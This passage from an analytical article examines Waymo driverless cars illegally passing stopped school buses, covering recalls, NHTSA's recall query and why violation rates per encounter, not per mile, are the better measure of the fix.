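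Here the car had stopped correctly, but a person who was supposed to help it gave the wrong answer. The November update may have fixed the fault it was meant to fix without fixing this one. By mid-January, Austin's total had risen to 24 (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, and it is investigating whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding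 that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, adds that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

Without that total and the dates, the claim that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show whether the cars improved. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks. If there had been 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1, yet 60% of the violations would have come after the fix. A growing fleet would raise that share further, since more cars meet more buses. Even a large improvement would not satisfy a hard rule, which allows no violations.

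At the end of November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three months earlier, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as an example of a scene that its vision-language model helps the car understand.

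### Counting encounters with buses

When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)). That record is compatible with the school bus violations because stopped school buses make up such a small part of the driving. Austin put Waymo's violations there at about 1.5 a week. If one in a hundred led to a collision, there would be one collision in about 67 weeks, or some 130 million miles of driving by the whole fleet. That crash would hardly change the fleet's average crash rate, even if the car had hit a child.

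Miles are the wrong unit for measuring how well a car follows the school bus rule, because the car can break the rule only when it meets a stopped bus with its signals on. It won't meet one on an empty freeway or at midnight. A better measure counts how often a car meets such a bus and how often it then fails to wait. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

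Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has given only a rough figure of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide. The table shows how much the choice of unit matters, assuming 3,000 encounters a week, two million miles a week and Austin's 1.5 violations.

| What we count | Violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| All miles | 1 in 1.3 million miles |
| All encounters with school buses | 1 in 2,000 encounters |
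| Encounters with the stop arm out, if these are a tenth of the total | 1 in 200 encounters |

The true rates were probably higher, because the table divides one city's known violations by the whole country's driving.

Comparisons with human drivers have the same difficulty. Americans illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week, and drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles. That is about one violation per 76,000 miles, which makes Waymo's rate per mile look 17 times better. But taxis may drive much of their distance in the evening and at weekends, when few school buses are running, and the survey estimate covers far more than one district's video footage. A fair comparison would use the share of human drivers and Waymo cars that passed a stopped bus when they met one. Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed its update had made the cars better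 than people at handling stopped school buses. That may well be right, but the claim needs figures per encounter to support it.

Counting encounters also makes the fix much easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 30,000 consecutive encounters without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks, whereas the driving in the RAND calculation would take years. Waymo can also stage encounters in a simulator or on a closed course before it releases the software. It validated the November update before the rollout, but those tests evidently didn't cover everything that later went wrong.

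A test of this kind has to start again after each update that could affect the cars' behaviour, and it has to include the different ways the cars can fail. Suppose a car asks a remote assistant for help in 1 encounter in 100. The 30,000 encounters would include only 300 such requests. Even if all 300 ended without a violation, the violation rate after a request could still be as high as 1%, a hundred times the limit that the whole test seems to support.

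Vishay Nihalani, a product manager at Waymo, told ABC News, "I don't think people should expect perfection," and added that the company's fixes had made such situations with school buses much less likely (Good Morning America). Phil Koopman, a critic of the company's approach, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo should keep its cars away from buses that are picking up or dropping off students until it can prove to school districts that it has completely solved the problem. The cars could avoid the hours when school buses run, or avoid known routes and stops.

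No number of clean encounters can prove that the problem is completely solved, so Koopman's condition, taken literally, would keep the cars away permanently. The proposal to avoid buses in the meantime is more practical. It works like a shield, because a car that never meets a loading bus can't pass one illegally, however poor its software is. Waymo has already used this kind of restriction on freeways. Earlier in 2026 it recalled its software because cars could drive into closed freeway construction zones, and according to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Waymo kept operating near school buses, which would be easier to defend if it published its violation rate per encounter.

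### What road records leave out

Road records contain only the violations that somebody noticed. The Atlanta incident became known through a media report, and Austin's through cameras on its buses. A district without such cameras, or one that never reviews its footage, might report no violations even if the cars behave as badly there. Differences between cities may therefore reflect how closely people looked. Waymo's sensors record every encounter, and its field monitoring found the 22 September event, which the company lists as the first. But a program that searches those recordings for violations also misses some, and outsiders can't measure what fraction.

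Citations are an even less complete record. The first event on Waymo's list led to none, and the company knew of only 12 related citations when Austin alone had documented more violations than that. The lack of citations since March is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. If the cars had met 60,000 school buses since then without a citation, the citation rate could still be as high as 1 in 20,000 encounters. If only a quarter of violations lead to a citation, the violation rate could be as high as 1 in 5,000. Schools also close for the summer, so eight months without a citation include far fewer than eight months of encounters.

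The causes of violations are seldom clear from a record of them. On video, a car that wrongly predicts what a bus will do looks the same as a car that was given a wrong answer by a remote assistant, but the two faults need different remedies. For this reason, NHTSA asked for the car's planned path in each incident, its predictions of what others would do, and an explanation of its decision. Even with this information, finding the cause can take a long time. When the NTSB published its preliminary report on the January incident, it had a detailed account of what the car and the assistant did but had not yet determined the probable cause.

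The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that the violations were harmless. In January 2026, Waymo said that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision. By the zero-failure bound, 24 violations without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to 12% per violation. Waymo's argument that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses is plausible, but 24 cases are far too few to confirm it.
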